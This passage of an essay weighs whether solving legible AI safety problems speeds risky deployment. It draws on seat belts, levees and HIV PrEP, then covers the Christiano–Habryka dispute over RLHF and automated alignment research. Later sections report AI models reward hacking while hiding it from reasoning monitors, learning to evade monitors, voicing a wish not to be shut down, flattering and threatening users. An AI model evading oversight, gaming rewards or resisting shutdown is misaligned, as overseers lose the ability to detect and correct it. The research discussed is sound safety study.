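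One racing study found a full offset. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (Potter, 2011) estimated that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. This estimate is less secure than the NASCAR findings because a single racing series over ten years provides few casualties. But it does show that a large offset is possible even when the people taking the risk are the ones who may die.

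### Levees

Flood defences can produce a larger response because they change where people live. A levee, an embankment that holds back a river or the sea, makes the land behind it flood less often, so people build there. A flood high enough to overtop or break the levee then destroys much more than it would have before they built. Geographers call this the levee effect, and the idea goes back to Gilbert White's *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945).

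The levee effect can increase the worst loss even when the average loss falls. Suppose a levee cuts the chance of a flood from 1 in 20 each year to 1 in 200, and the property at risk grows from $100 million to $500 million. The average annual loss falls from $5 million to $2.5 million, but a single flood now destroys five times as much. If the property grew more than tenfold, the average loss would rise too.

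The best-known example is New Orleans, where the federal government began a large flood-protection project after a hurricane flooded parts of the city in 1965. Raymond Burby points out in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006) that nearly four fifths of the project's expected benefits came from new development that the levees would make possible. Planners had therefore foreseen that people would build behind the levees, and counted this as a benefit. In 2005 the defences failed during Hurricane Katrina, and about 80% of the city flooded. It's hard to say how much of the damage the levees caused, because some of the building would have happened without them. New Orleans is also famous because its defences failed, so it may not be a typical case.

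A comparison along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh is more informative, because neighbouring areas there have had different levels of protection since the 1960s. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality along the Jamuna River, Bangladesh* (Ferdous et al., 2020) compared two urban and two rural areas. The better-protected areas had larger increases in population density and higher death rates in the 2017 floods. Four areas are too few to be sure of the cause, and governments may build better defences in places that are already growing. But the difference in death rates suggests that a larger population was not the only factor, and perhaps people behind levees were less prepared.

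### Drugs that prevent HIV

Medical research can use random assignment, which research on roads and rivers lacks. People without HIV can take pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), drugs that greatly reduce the chance of catching it. Some doctors feared that people taking PrEP would stop using condoms.

The PROUD trial (McCormack et al., 2016) assigned 544 men in England who have sex with men to receive PrEP either immediately or after a one-year wait. The men knew which group they were in, so they could change their behaviour in response. Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with twenty in the delayed group, a reduction of 86% after adjusting for time in the trial. Other sexually transmitted infections were about equally common in both groups, although more men in the immediate group reported condomless sex with many partners. The trial was too short to show how behaviour would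 change over several years, or once PrEP became widely known.

A review of 17 studies in which people knew they were taking PrEP found more of a change in behaviour (Traeger et al., 2018). It reported that condomless sex increased in most of the studies, and that the odds of rectal chlamydia were about 59% higher with PrEP. Most of the studies had no randomised comparison group, and people on PrEP are tested more often, so more of their infections are found.

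PrEP prevents HIV even if people change their behaviour, but that change may expose them to infections PrEP doesn't protect against. Similarly, measures that protect drivers may expose pedestrians and pit crews to riskier driving. Dai worries that solving legible AI safety problems could likewise encourage developers to deploy systems with illegible problems, though the resulting harm may be harder to undo than chlamydia, which is usually easy to treat.

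### When the offset is large

People can respond only to protection they notice. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, the new danger was obvious to drivers. Building Speed reports that car insurance claims were 40% lower for six weeks, then returned to normal as the change became familiar. A safety device that drivers forget about should therefore encourage less recklessness than one they keep in mind.

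The reward for extra risk matters too. Driving faster saves an ordinary driver a few minutes but may win a racing driver the race. *The Demand for Aggressive Behavior in American Stock Car Racing* (2011) found that aggressive driving strongly increases NASCAR's television audience, so NASCAR itself has some reason to tolerate it. A levee can let developers build a suburb on cheap, wet floodplain land.

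An offset is also likely to be larger when other people suffer most of the harm. A racing driver who takes a risk may still wreck the car and lose the race, but a property developer can sell the houses behind a levee long before it fails, leaving the buyers and the government to pay for the damage.

No study has varied these conditions one at a time, and the domains differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, it suggests that seat belts are a poor guide to how AI companies will behave, because a company will usually notice a safety fix it installed itself, it may earn billions from a more capable system, and most of the people harmed in a catastrophe would be outsiders. The worst catastrophes would also put the lives of the company's leaders at risk, but the evidence from Formula One suggests that personal danger doesn't always make people cautious.

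### Learning from repeated accidents

Road deaths happen every day, so drivers and regulators can find out whether a safety device works and correct their mistakes. If NASCAR's restraints had led to more injuries, officials could have changed the rules after a season. Nobody could make that correction after an irreversible AI catastrophe. Levees are a closer comparison, because decades can pass between failures while people keep building behind them, and those years provide little evidence of whether the levee will withstand a severe flood, but even after Katrina, engineers could rebuild the defences.

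Averages are also less useful when only a few organisations make the decisions. The seat-belt studies combine millions of drivers, so a handful who respond recklessly barely affect the result. If one of three or four leading AI developers responded very recklessly, the added risk could outweigh the restraint of all the others.

Cohen and Einav had roughly 40,000 deaths a year to study and still could not tell whether seat belts had slightly raised or slightly lowered deaths outside cars. Researchers will never have that much data on AI catastrophes. Without waiting for a disaster, they could still measure part of the behavioural effect, such as how much sooner a company releases a model after a fix or how much more freedom it gives the model to act.

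## The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF is the subject of the most detailed attempt to estimate how much a safety technique has sped up AI development. Safety researchers developed it, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. In January and February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch, Paul Christiano, who had led much of the early work on RLHF, argued about its effects with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. They compared estimates of the speedup, measured in weeks.

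### How the method works

A model fresh from pre-training continues whatever text someone gives it. If the text is a question, the model may produce more questions instead of an answer. RLHF makes it more likely to give the kind of answer people want, usually in four steps:

1. People write examples of good answers, and developers train the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
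3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
4. The first model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually stops the model from drifting too far from where it started.

In the standard version, if answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Once the reward model works, developers can train on far more answers than people could read.

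Imitation only shows a model what good answers look like, whereas reinforcement learning also teaches it which of its own answers to avoid. But the model learns to give answers that its raters approve of, and those are the correct answers only when the raters can tell what is correct. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes this as the method's main weakness and argues that people won't be able to reliably supervise models far more capable than themselves.

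### Why safety researchers developed it

Christiano thought it more promising to train AI systems on people's judgements of their actions than to write down human values as a formula. He expected the simple version of this approach to have problems eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and a model might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. He hoped that more elaborate methods, such as having AI systems help people judge difficult work, would address these problems. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought that even the simple version would need too much expensive human feedback, so they weren't interested in how it might fail later.

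When Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered generating feedback automatically to show that a practical amount of feedback was enough. His manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that feedback from people would be more convincing. The first project worked surprisingly well. An early trial with language models did not, and a larger team under Geoffrey Irving did not finish OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models until 2019. Christiano later took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for products. He left at the start of 2021.

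### From autocomplete to ChatGPT

OpenAI's early language models were hard to use because customers had to set up each request carefully with examples. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, recounts how this changed. OpenAI first trained models to follow instructions, then built a chat assistant on GPT-3.5, which had finished its initial training in early 2022. Chat also made the training easier. Raters had found it hard to judge whether a continuation of a text was helpful, but they had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk.

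*Is AI alignment on track?* gives RLHF nearly all the credit for ChatGPT and Claude, arguing that neither would have existed without it. Schulman thought someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, by having people edit the model's answers, training it on the edited versions, and repeating the process several times. He did not think one round of training on human-written answers would have been enough.

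Further training kept making the product more valuable after the launch. By 2024, GPT-4 scored about 100 points higher than its original version on the Elo scale, which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers. With a lead of that size, people would prefer the newer version about 64% of the time. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training, which includes RLHF but also better data and repeated rounds of deployment and data collection.

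### Christiano's defence

In January 2023, Christiano mainly argued that researchers need basic fixes before they can study harder problems. Before anyone has built RLHF, a warning about how it will eventually fail is speculative, and most researchers will ignore it while models still have many simpler faults. Once RLHF exists, researchers can study its failures directly. For example, they could train a model with a weak overseer and see whether it behaves well until it finds a way to overcome that overseer. More ambitious methods, such as debate, would also need some of the same components. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge a question too hard to judge alone.

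This explains why somebody had to develop RLHF eventually, but not why safety researchers had to do it by 2020. Christiano acknowledged this problem in the comments on his post. Most of the follow-up research had not worked well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only on later models, so safety researchers could have let others develop RLHF and worked on something else. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. He considered this the most compelling argument that his work had achieved little, which is a different criticism from saying that it did harm.

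He also thought others would have adopted RLHF anyway, because it is a natural thing to try and became more valuable as models improved. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, objects that markets find such improvements quickly only under heavy competition, and that the few researchers at the cutting edge faced little market pressure before ChatGPT. This objection makes a delay of some months, or even years, more believable, but doesn't make it likely that nobody would ever have used the method. Conjecture accepts that something similar might have happened eventually.

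Christiano's third argument was that avoiding RLHF would have delayed progress and made it more abrupt, because people would have kept underestimating what AI could do and then invested faster once they found out. He preferred that the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, presumably because a developer already spending $10 billion has less room for a sudden tenfold increase. He compared keeping AI unhelpful to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters oppose new ones.

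In a late-2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he guessed at the size of this rebound. He thought that if AI development slowed by a year, faster progress afterwards would cancel half of the delay, or maybe two thirds, leaving a net delay of four to six months. On those figures, a third to a half of any harm RLHF did by speeding up AI development would remain after the rebound.

### Whether another method would have worked

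Habryka thought that RLHF had removed an obstacle to the commercial use of AI. Companies had struggled to stop earlier chatbots from saying controversial things, and he believed that RLHF was a much easier way to prevent this than writing enough examples of good behaviour. Although GPT-3 came out in 2020, he said no other capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF by the time of ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He had been predicting for about two years that RLHF would remove a commercial obstacle, and recalled that Christiano had thought a large effect unlikely.

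Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because OpenAI had designed it for conversation with ordinary users and made it easy to try, and because the public had not noticed how much models had improved. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. As evidence, he cited comparisons that found a real but modest difference between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF.

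A third participant suggested a way to reconcile the two views. RLHF might improve good answers only modestly but do much more to prevent bad ones, which are a company's main worry when it decides whether to release a chatbot. Tests on ordinary questions would then understate RLHF's commercial value.

Habryka saw support for his view in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. The independent writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney was what a company got from the next best method, and it was "economically unviable". He was willing to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave Sydney with much worse failures than ChatGPT had.

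Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, unlike text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA chatbot, neither of which had RLHF. Sydney also searched the web, so users could publish text to influence it. Given these differences, Sydney shows that careless training without RLHF can produce an embarrassing product, but not that careful training without RLHF would have done so. Schulman's later account supports an intermediate view, that a good substitute for RLHF existed but took considerable work.

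The episode also complicates the claim that the lack of RLHF was delaying deployment. If Branwen was right, Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies, released a chatbot without it. Microsoft then responded to the bad publicity by limiting the length of conversations. The lack of RLHF may therefore have restricted how people could use the chatbot more than it delayed the release.

### How many weeks ChatGPT cost

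Habryka put ChatGPT's effect at $10 billion, out of a total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. He guessed that this total could vary by about 50% from year to year and that half of the variation depended on how well particular products did, which comes to $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would need to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to have a $10 billion effect, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far.

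Christiano first objected that if every important event had effects this large, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He later said this was partly wrong, because independent effects partly cancel. A hundred independent events that each push investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion.

After learning the total Habryka had in mind, Christiano guessed that the resulting 2% to 5% increase would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. For comparison, 2% to 5% of a year is about one to two and a half weeks.

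| What the estimate covers | Who made it | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| A 2% to 5% increase in AI investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT, all things considered | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |

Habryka's range for ChatGPT is higher for two reasons. First, he expected much of the new money to go directly towards building very powerful AI, so he thought it would speed that up three to five times as much as average AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Second, he saw a small probability that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies such as Microsoft and Google, which accounts for the rest of the difference. He soon raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after the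 bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months.

The estimate of total AI investment matters just as much. One commenter thought Habryka's figure was far too high, because if four large technology companies each spent $50 billion, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI. The commenter guessed that the major companies would spend a total of about $50 billion in 2023. An extra $10 billion would be 20% of that, which at Christiano's own conversion rate would shorten AI timelines by eight to ten weeks. Christiano's low estimate therefore depends partly on accepting Habryka's broad definition of AI investment.

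Christiano's estimate of a few days covers only his own part in RLHF and early language-model training. He guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over four years, and 0.3% of that time is about four days. He thought this would put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten.

Judging RLHF itself also requires estimating how much of ChatGPT's effect depended on it. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half, which puts its effect at four to eight weeks or more. Christiano did not give a share, but he expected other methods to work nearly as well. If the share was a tenth, his estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT implies one to three days for RLHF. The disagreement about whether other methods could have replaced RLHF therefore matters about as much as the disagreement about money.

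Dai's argument is about risk, so the lost weeks have to be converted into a probability of catastrophe. In the two-problem model, with deployment in year 5, each lost week raises that probability by about 0.06 percentage points. Christiano's range for ChatGPT then becomes 0.06 to 0.23 points, and Habryka's becomes 0.5 to 0.9. These figures depend on the model's invented inputs, but they show that a small direct benefit could offset the lost time. If RLHF and the research it made possible lowered the risk by one percentage point, that would outweigh even 16 lost weeks. Neither Christiano nor Habryka estimated this benefit, so their exchange can't show whether RLHF raised or lowered expected risk.

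### Later reassessments

By late 2023 Christiano was somewhat more worried about acceleration. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done net harm by speeding up AI. But he thought it was much less harmful than other acceleration because it had also made governments start preparing. If ChatGPT had not drawn the public's attention, a later and more capable model might have, leaving less time before AI became dangerous. He still thought alignment work was worthwhile overall, because he expected it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover significantly before it sped up AI by as much as a year. He also still believed that others would eventually have developed RLHF without him.

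Christiano also accepted that alignment makes AI more useful for bad purposes. An authoritarian ruler depends on many people, who can refuse to cooperate, but could replace them with AI systems that reliably obey. Someone who worries more about this than about AI takeover could reasonably conclude that alignment work does net harm. Christiano thought withholding alignment had greater downsides than almost any other way to guard against such uses, and that limiting computing power or the development of powerful AI would be much better.

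In the same interview he argued that alignment work could do net harm by speeding up AI progress only if other preparations, such as new policies, also needed the lost time. The argument holds if alignment is a single task, but if it consists of several problems, as Dai assumes, progress on one can speed up AI and leave less time for the others.

Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises a more recent interview with Christiano, who had by then joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He thought that better grading of models' work, and fixes for models that exploit flaws in the grading, would help for the next few generations. But he did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping much more capable AI under control. He wanted AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.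 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now".

Christiano's support for a pause in 2026 is compatible with his defence of RLHF. He said in 2023 that slowing down becomes more worthwhile as the world gets better at using the time. Halting work on algorithms also slows AI much more directly than leaving chatbots unhelpful.

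### Whether RLHF hides problems

Like Wentworth, some critics thought RLHF could leave a model with faults that raters miss. They added that the model's good behaviour might give developers false confidence.

Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to study the underlying faults. They can also use RLHF to create realistic examples of hidden faults, by having weak overseers rate the outputs and stronger ones check the results. He doubted that visible faults would push companies towards deeper solutions without RLHF. He thought companies would more likely hide the faults with a cruder method or adopt RLHF a little later.

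His reply is convincing about what researchers *can* do, but a developer in a hurry may not do it. OpenAI, for example, relied on good test results to release an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, despite some testers' doubts.

People have also blamed RLHF for faults with other causes. One much-discussed post blamed it for models losing the variety in their answers, but the model examined, text-davinci-002, had not been trained with RLHF. Anthropic researchers found that models trained with RLHF were more likely to express a wish not to be shut down, but a commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that the researchers had found much the same in large models without it.

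Google has since measured a case in which training did hide a problem. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, it analysed an existing training run for signs of reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

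Anyone who checked only the reasoning would have thought the model was hacking less. If hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46.

Training can teach a model to avoid detection. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can favour breaking a safety rule whenever doing so has a higher expected reward than obeying it, even after penalties for the violations a monitor catches. For example, if breaking the rule earns 3 extra points and the penalty for getting caught is 10, training favours breaking it when the monitor catches less than 30% of violations. A better monitor helps, but it also gives the model more to gain from learning to evade it.

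A fix that treats only the symptoms can turn a legible problem into an illegible one. The developer sees fewer signs of trouble and deploys sooner, though the system is no safer. This is worse than the situation in Dai's argument, where the fix at least solves its intended problem.

Google's result does not show that RLHF has this effect. It comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. The training also acted on the model's reasoning, whereas RLHF usually rewards the finished answer. In a comparable run where the training did not act on the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them. Google could detect the change because it could identify hacks without relying on what the model wrote. A similar test of RLHF would require counting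 the faults that raters miss and checking whether they become more common as the ratings improve.

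## Why the answer depends on when a problem is solved

Christiano defended his work on RLHF partly by arguing that others would have developed the method without him. The same is true of most safety problems that companies care about. If one researcher doesn't solve such a problem, somebody else probably will, months or years later. One researcher's work therefore mostly changes when the solution arrives and what form it takes, rather than whether the problem is solved.

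### What others would have done anyway

Work is replaceable to the degree that others would have done it anyway, perhaps later. Replaceable work can still have an effect by making things happen sooner or differently. Christiano pointed out in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that if it couldn't, scaling up language models would have had no effect on the arrival of advanced AI, since people would have done it anyway for other reasons.

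In the dispute over ChatGPT, he called replaceability "a huge correction term" and wanted to know how much investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long. If ChatGPT attracted $10 billion that investors would otherwise have put into AI six months later, companies got that money six months early rather than getting an extra $10 billion.

If others would soon have solved a problem anyway, solving it first does less good as well as less harm. Solving it a month earlier can bring deployment forward by a month at most, but it also provides only a month of extra protection. A researcher who counts the harm as smaller for this reason should count the benefit as smaller too. The form of the solution may have a more lasting effect, because a careful design can stay in use long after others would have produced a worse one.

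Conjecture objects to the excuse that others would soon do the same harmful work. If every alignment researcher decides that their own small acceleration of AI doesn't matter, the accelerations add up. If fifty people each bring dangerous AI forward by a week, it arrives almost a year sooner. Conjecture also argues that a small advance made early has large effects later, because progress looks exponential until a line of research runs out.

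The point about exponential growth is weaker than it looks. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and a new technique makes systems 10% more capable. Every later level of capability then arrives about seven weeks sooner, whether the technique is introduced in year 1 or year 10. The time gained stays the same even as the gap in capability widens. If others would have found the technique before AI became dangerous, then dangerous AI arrives no sooner, except through whatever people did with the head start. An early advance can bring later capabilities forward by more than seven weeks if it also speeds up further progress, for example by attracting investment.

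A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* saw Dai's whole argument as an application of replaceability. Companies have strong reasons to solve any problem that stops them from selling a product, so outsiders who work on those problems mostly affect when they are solved.

### Adding dates to the two-problem model

In the two-problem model, A is a problem that leaders can see and B is one that they can't. Once someone has solved A, the risk from deploying in year *t* is 0.5 × e^(−0.1*t*). Now suppose that the developer needs until year 5 to build the system. If it also waits for a solution to A, then

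deployment year = the later of year 5 and the year in which someone solves A.

Solving a safety problem earlier raises the risk only when that problem is the last obstacle to deployment. Solving it in year 2 instead of year 4 leaves deployment in year 5 and the risk at 30.3%, but solving it in year 6 instead of year 8 brings deployment forward by two years and raises the risk from 22.5% to 27.4%.

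A developer that doesn't wait will deploy in year 5 whether or not A is solved. If A is still unsolved then and carries a 30% risk of its own, the total risk is 51.2%.

| When someone solves A | Risk if the developer waits for A | Risk if it doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 instead of year 4 | 30.3% either way | 30.3% either way |
| Year 4 instead of year 6 | Rises from 27.4% to 30.3% | Falls from 51.2% to 30.3% |
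| Year 6 instead of year 8 | Rises from 22.5% to 27.4% | 51.2% either way |

Solving problem A in year 4 instead of year 6 does net harm only if the chance that the developer would wait is above 88%. Solving it in year 6 instead of year 8 looks worse, because the fix comes too late to help if the developer has already deployed. This is partly because, in the model, all the danger comes at the moment of deployment. If the danger continued afterwards, the earlier fix would provide two more years of protection.

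Nobody knows when dangerous systems will be ready. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that there is too little evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that this should affect how people divide the work between them. Suppose the system is equally likely to be ready in year 3, 5, 7 or 9, and someone solves A in year 4 instead of year 6. Expected risk then rises by about 2.2 percentage points if the developer waits and falls by about 5.2 points if it doesn't. The threshold, meaning the chance of waiting above which solving A earlier raises expected risk, drops from 88% to 70%. If the system is ready in year 3, solving A earlier shortens the wait by two years, but it comes too late to reduce the risk from a developer that didn't wait.

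Whether a fix is the last obstacle also depends on other people's work. Suppose the developer is waiting for solutions to two legible problems, both expected in year 8. Solving only one of them in year 6 doesn't change the deployment date. If somebody else solves the other in year 6 too, deployment comes two years earlier, so the two fixes together raise the risk even though neither would have done so alone.

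### Starting early or waiting

The case for doing safety work late is that people see distant problems poorly, which Ord called nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Researchers who start decades ahead may choose the wrong danger, or the wrong part of it, or do work that ordinary AI research would have done anyway. Ord thought early research on a specific problem could easily achieve less than a tenth of what the same effort would achieve later. Christiano's experience fits this, since debate and similar methods turned out to need much larger models than he had expected.

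Researchers who work on a problem late can also study real systems, which is why Christiano and one of Dai's commenters expect safety work to be most valuable then. These researchers can test a remedy, see how it fails, and try again. They should also be able to demonstrate many of the dangers by deliberately building faults into small models.

People usually make this argument in favour of working on legible problems, but it also implies that ending a wait does more harm. Suppose the yearly rate of progress on B is only 0.05 until year 5 and then jumps to 0.3, because researchers finally have the system to study. Waiting from year 5 to year 8 then cuts the risk from 38.9% to 15.8%. A solution to A that ends the wait in year 5 therefore loses a risk reduction of 23 percentage points instead of 8. It does net harm if the chance that the developer would have waited is above 44%, compared with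 73% under steady progress. This applies only if researchers outside the company, or staff who aren't busy preparing the launch, can use the finished system during the wait.

One argument for early work is that some research has a long lead time. Ord compares deep research to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish one storey before starting the next, so extra workers at the end can't make up for a late start. He was less certain of this than of his other points, because the business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

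In a footnote to his post, Dai read Christiano's defence of RLHF as an argument of this kind, since Christiano treats a legible problem as a step towards a less legible one. Dai questioned how promising the existing plans for the later steps were. He also wanted Christiano to consider whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to aim for.

Early work also protects against AI arriving sooner than expected, or developers refusing to wait. Ord credits this argument to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AI arrives early, few people will have worked on the problem, so each extra year of work will matter more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI arrives after only 100 person-years of work, and a 90% chance that it arrives after 10,000. If the value of an extra year is inversely proportional to the total, a year of work done now is worth about twelve times as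 much as one done too late to help if AI arrives early. With these invented numbers, that would roughly cancel a tenfold loss from nearsightedness.

Ord also distinguished research on a specific danger from work that improves all later work, such as training people, attracting researchers, or finding out that the field is heading in the wrong direction. He thought the second kind could be worth ten times as much if people did it early. Making an illegible problem legible is work of this second kind, because it changes what other people work on.

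In 2014, when surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, Ord recommended favouring this groundwork for a decade and then doing more research on specific risks. That decade has passed, so by his schedule the balance should already have shifted towards specific research, and it should shift further for anyone who expects dangerous AI well before 2040.

### What companies won't do themselves

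Buck Shlegeris uses replaceability to choose which research to do. In his talk *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* (2023), he imagines a company that is about to build AI powerful enough to transform the world, and that fears a rival's system will cause a catastrophe if it holds back. He first works out what a sensible company would do in that position without his help, then asks whether research done now would improve on that plan.

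Many good ideas fail this test. For example, a company could use AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems. Shlegeris thought this so obvious that companies would do it even if no safety researcher had suggested it. A researcher can still pass the test by developing a better way to do the checking than the company would have developed on its own.

He was especially keen on experiments that produce small, real examples of the failures people fear, such as a model that behaves well until it thinks it can get away with seizing power. Researchers could then test many low-effort remedies on those examples. He expected time to run out before more ambitious research, such as methods guaranteed to work in the worst case, was finished. On this view, demonstrations should come early and low-effort remedies later, while ambitious research has to start early to have any chance of being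 ready.

Shlegeris guessed that thinking in terms of this test had made his previous year's research perhaps twice as useful, but he thought he might later decide that it had been a waste of time. The test depends on predicting what a company will do years ahead. If its leaders turn out to be careless, their plan may lack even obvious precautions, and outsiders could do more good by getting them to adopt those precautions than by inventing better ones.

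### Differential technology development

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general argument about the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that people should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, particularly those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for people who fund and govern research, which they called differential technology development. They recommended using the relative timing of technologies to reduce risk, for example by advancing a safety feature or a safer substitute before the dangerous technology spreads.

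The principle applies even if every technology will arrive eventually. Suppose all research in the two-problem model becomes twice as fast. The system is ready in year 2.5 instead of year 5, someone solves A in year 4 instead of year 8, and the rate of progress on B doubles to 0.2. A developer that waits for A deploys in year 4, and the risk is 22.5%, the same as before. If everything except progress on B speeds up, the risk rises to 33.5%, because there is less time to solve B before deployment.

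People usually use the principle to favour safety research over research that makes AI more powerful. Dai's argument extends it to the order of safety fixes. Even if two fixes both work, the world may be safer if one of them arrives first. A funder who speeds up everything labelled "safety" could bring forward the solution to A while B remains unsolved.

### Research by AI agents

AI agents now do some safety research, and they are much better at some kinds than others. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* explains that many researchers want this help because making advanced AI safe may take a lot of work in a short time, and people are slow and few.

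In an early experiment described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, after 800 hours of work costing about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the performance gap between relying on the weaker model and training on correct answers.

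Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults, including deception, excessive agreement with users and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small model, and tested each proposal after about half an hour of training. The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five tests at once, without seeing another test that Chen and colleagues held back. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the score on the hidden test, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

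Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Some of the agents' lead is also luck, because their result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

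In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its safety training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on an audit of the same ten faults to 65%. Anthropic's released version, which had full safety training, scored 72%.

In all of this work, the agents relied on tests to find out whether a method had succeeded. Agents do much worse when they have to judge what is worth trying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Most models did little better than chance (50%). Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although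 both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

People find this hard too. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues reached 77% partly by keeping only pairs with confident, clearly different ratings. With so few pairs, each model's score could also be off by about ten percentage points.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger study, found a similar weakness in AI research generally. It compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with the papers researchers later published. The models proposed the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest behind the published work on their chance of success.

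These weaknesses did not stop the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments, because trial and error can make up for poor judgement when each trial takes half an hour. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results. An agent working on metaethics, or on whether AI will slowly damage its users' values, cannot correct its mistakes with such quick trials.

Automation is therefore likely to speed up A more than B, which is the case that raised the risk to 33.5%. Chen and colleagues similarly fear that safety could improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on safety is harder to get. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has been working for days, so researchers will need long and expensive experiments to find them.

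### Which work to do now

If a cheap agent can fix a measurable, well-defined fault within a day, a person who spends months on the same fault barely changes when the fix arrives. That person's work then has little benefit, but it also does little to bring deployment forward. If agents solve every measurable problem before a dangerous system is ready, those problems will never be the last obstacle to deployment. Dai's warning about solving them would then matter less, and his advice to work on illegible problems would matter more, because developers would have no reason to wait while others worked on B.

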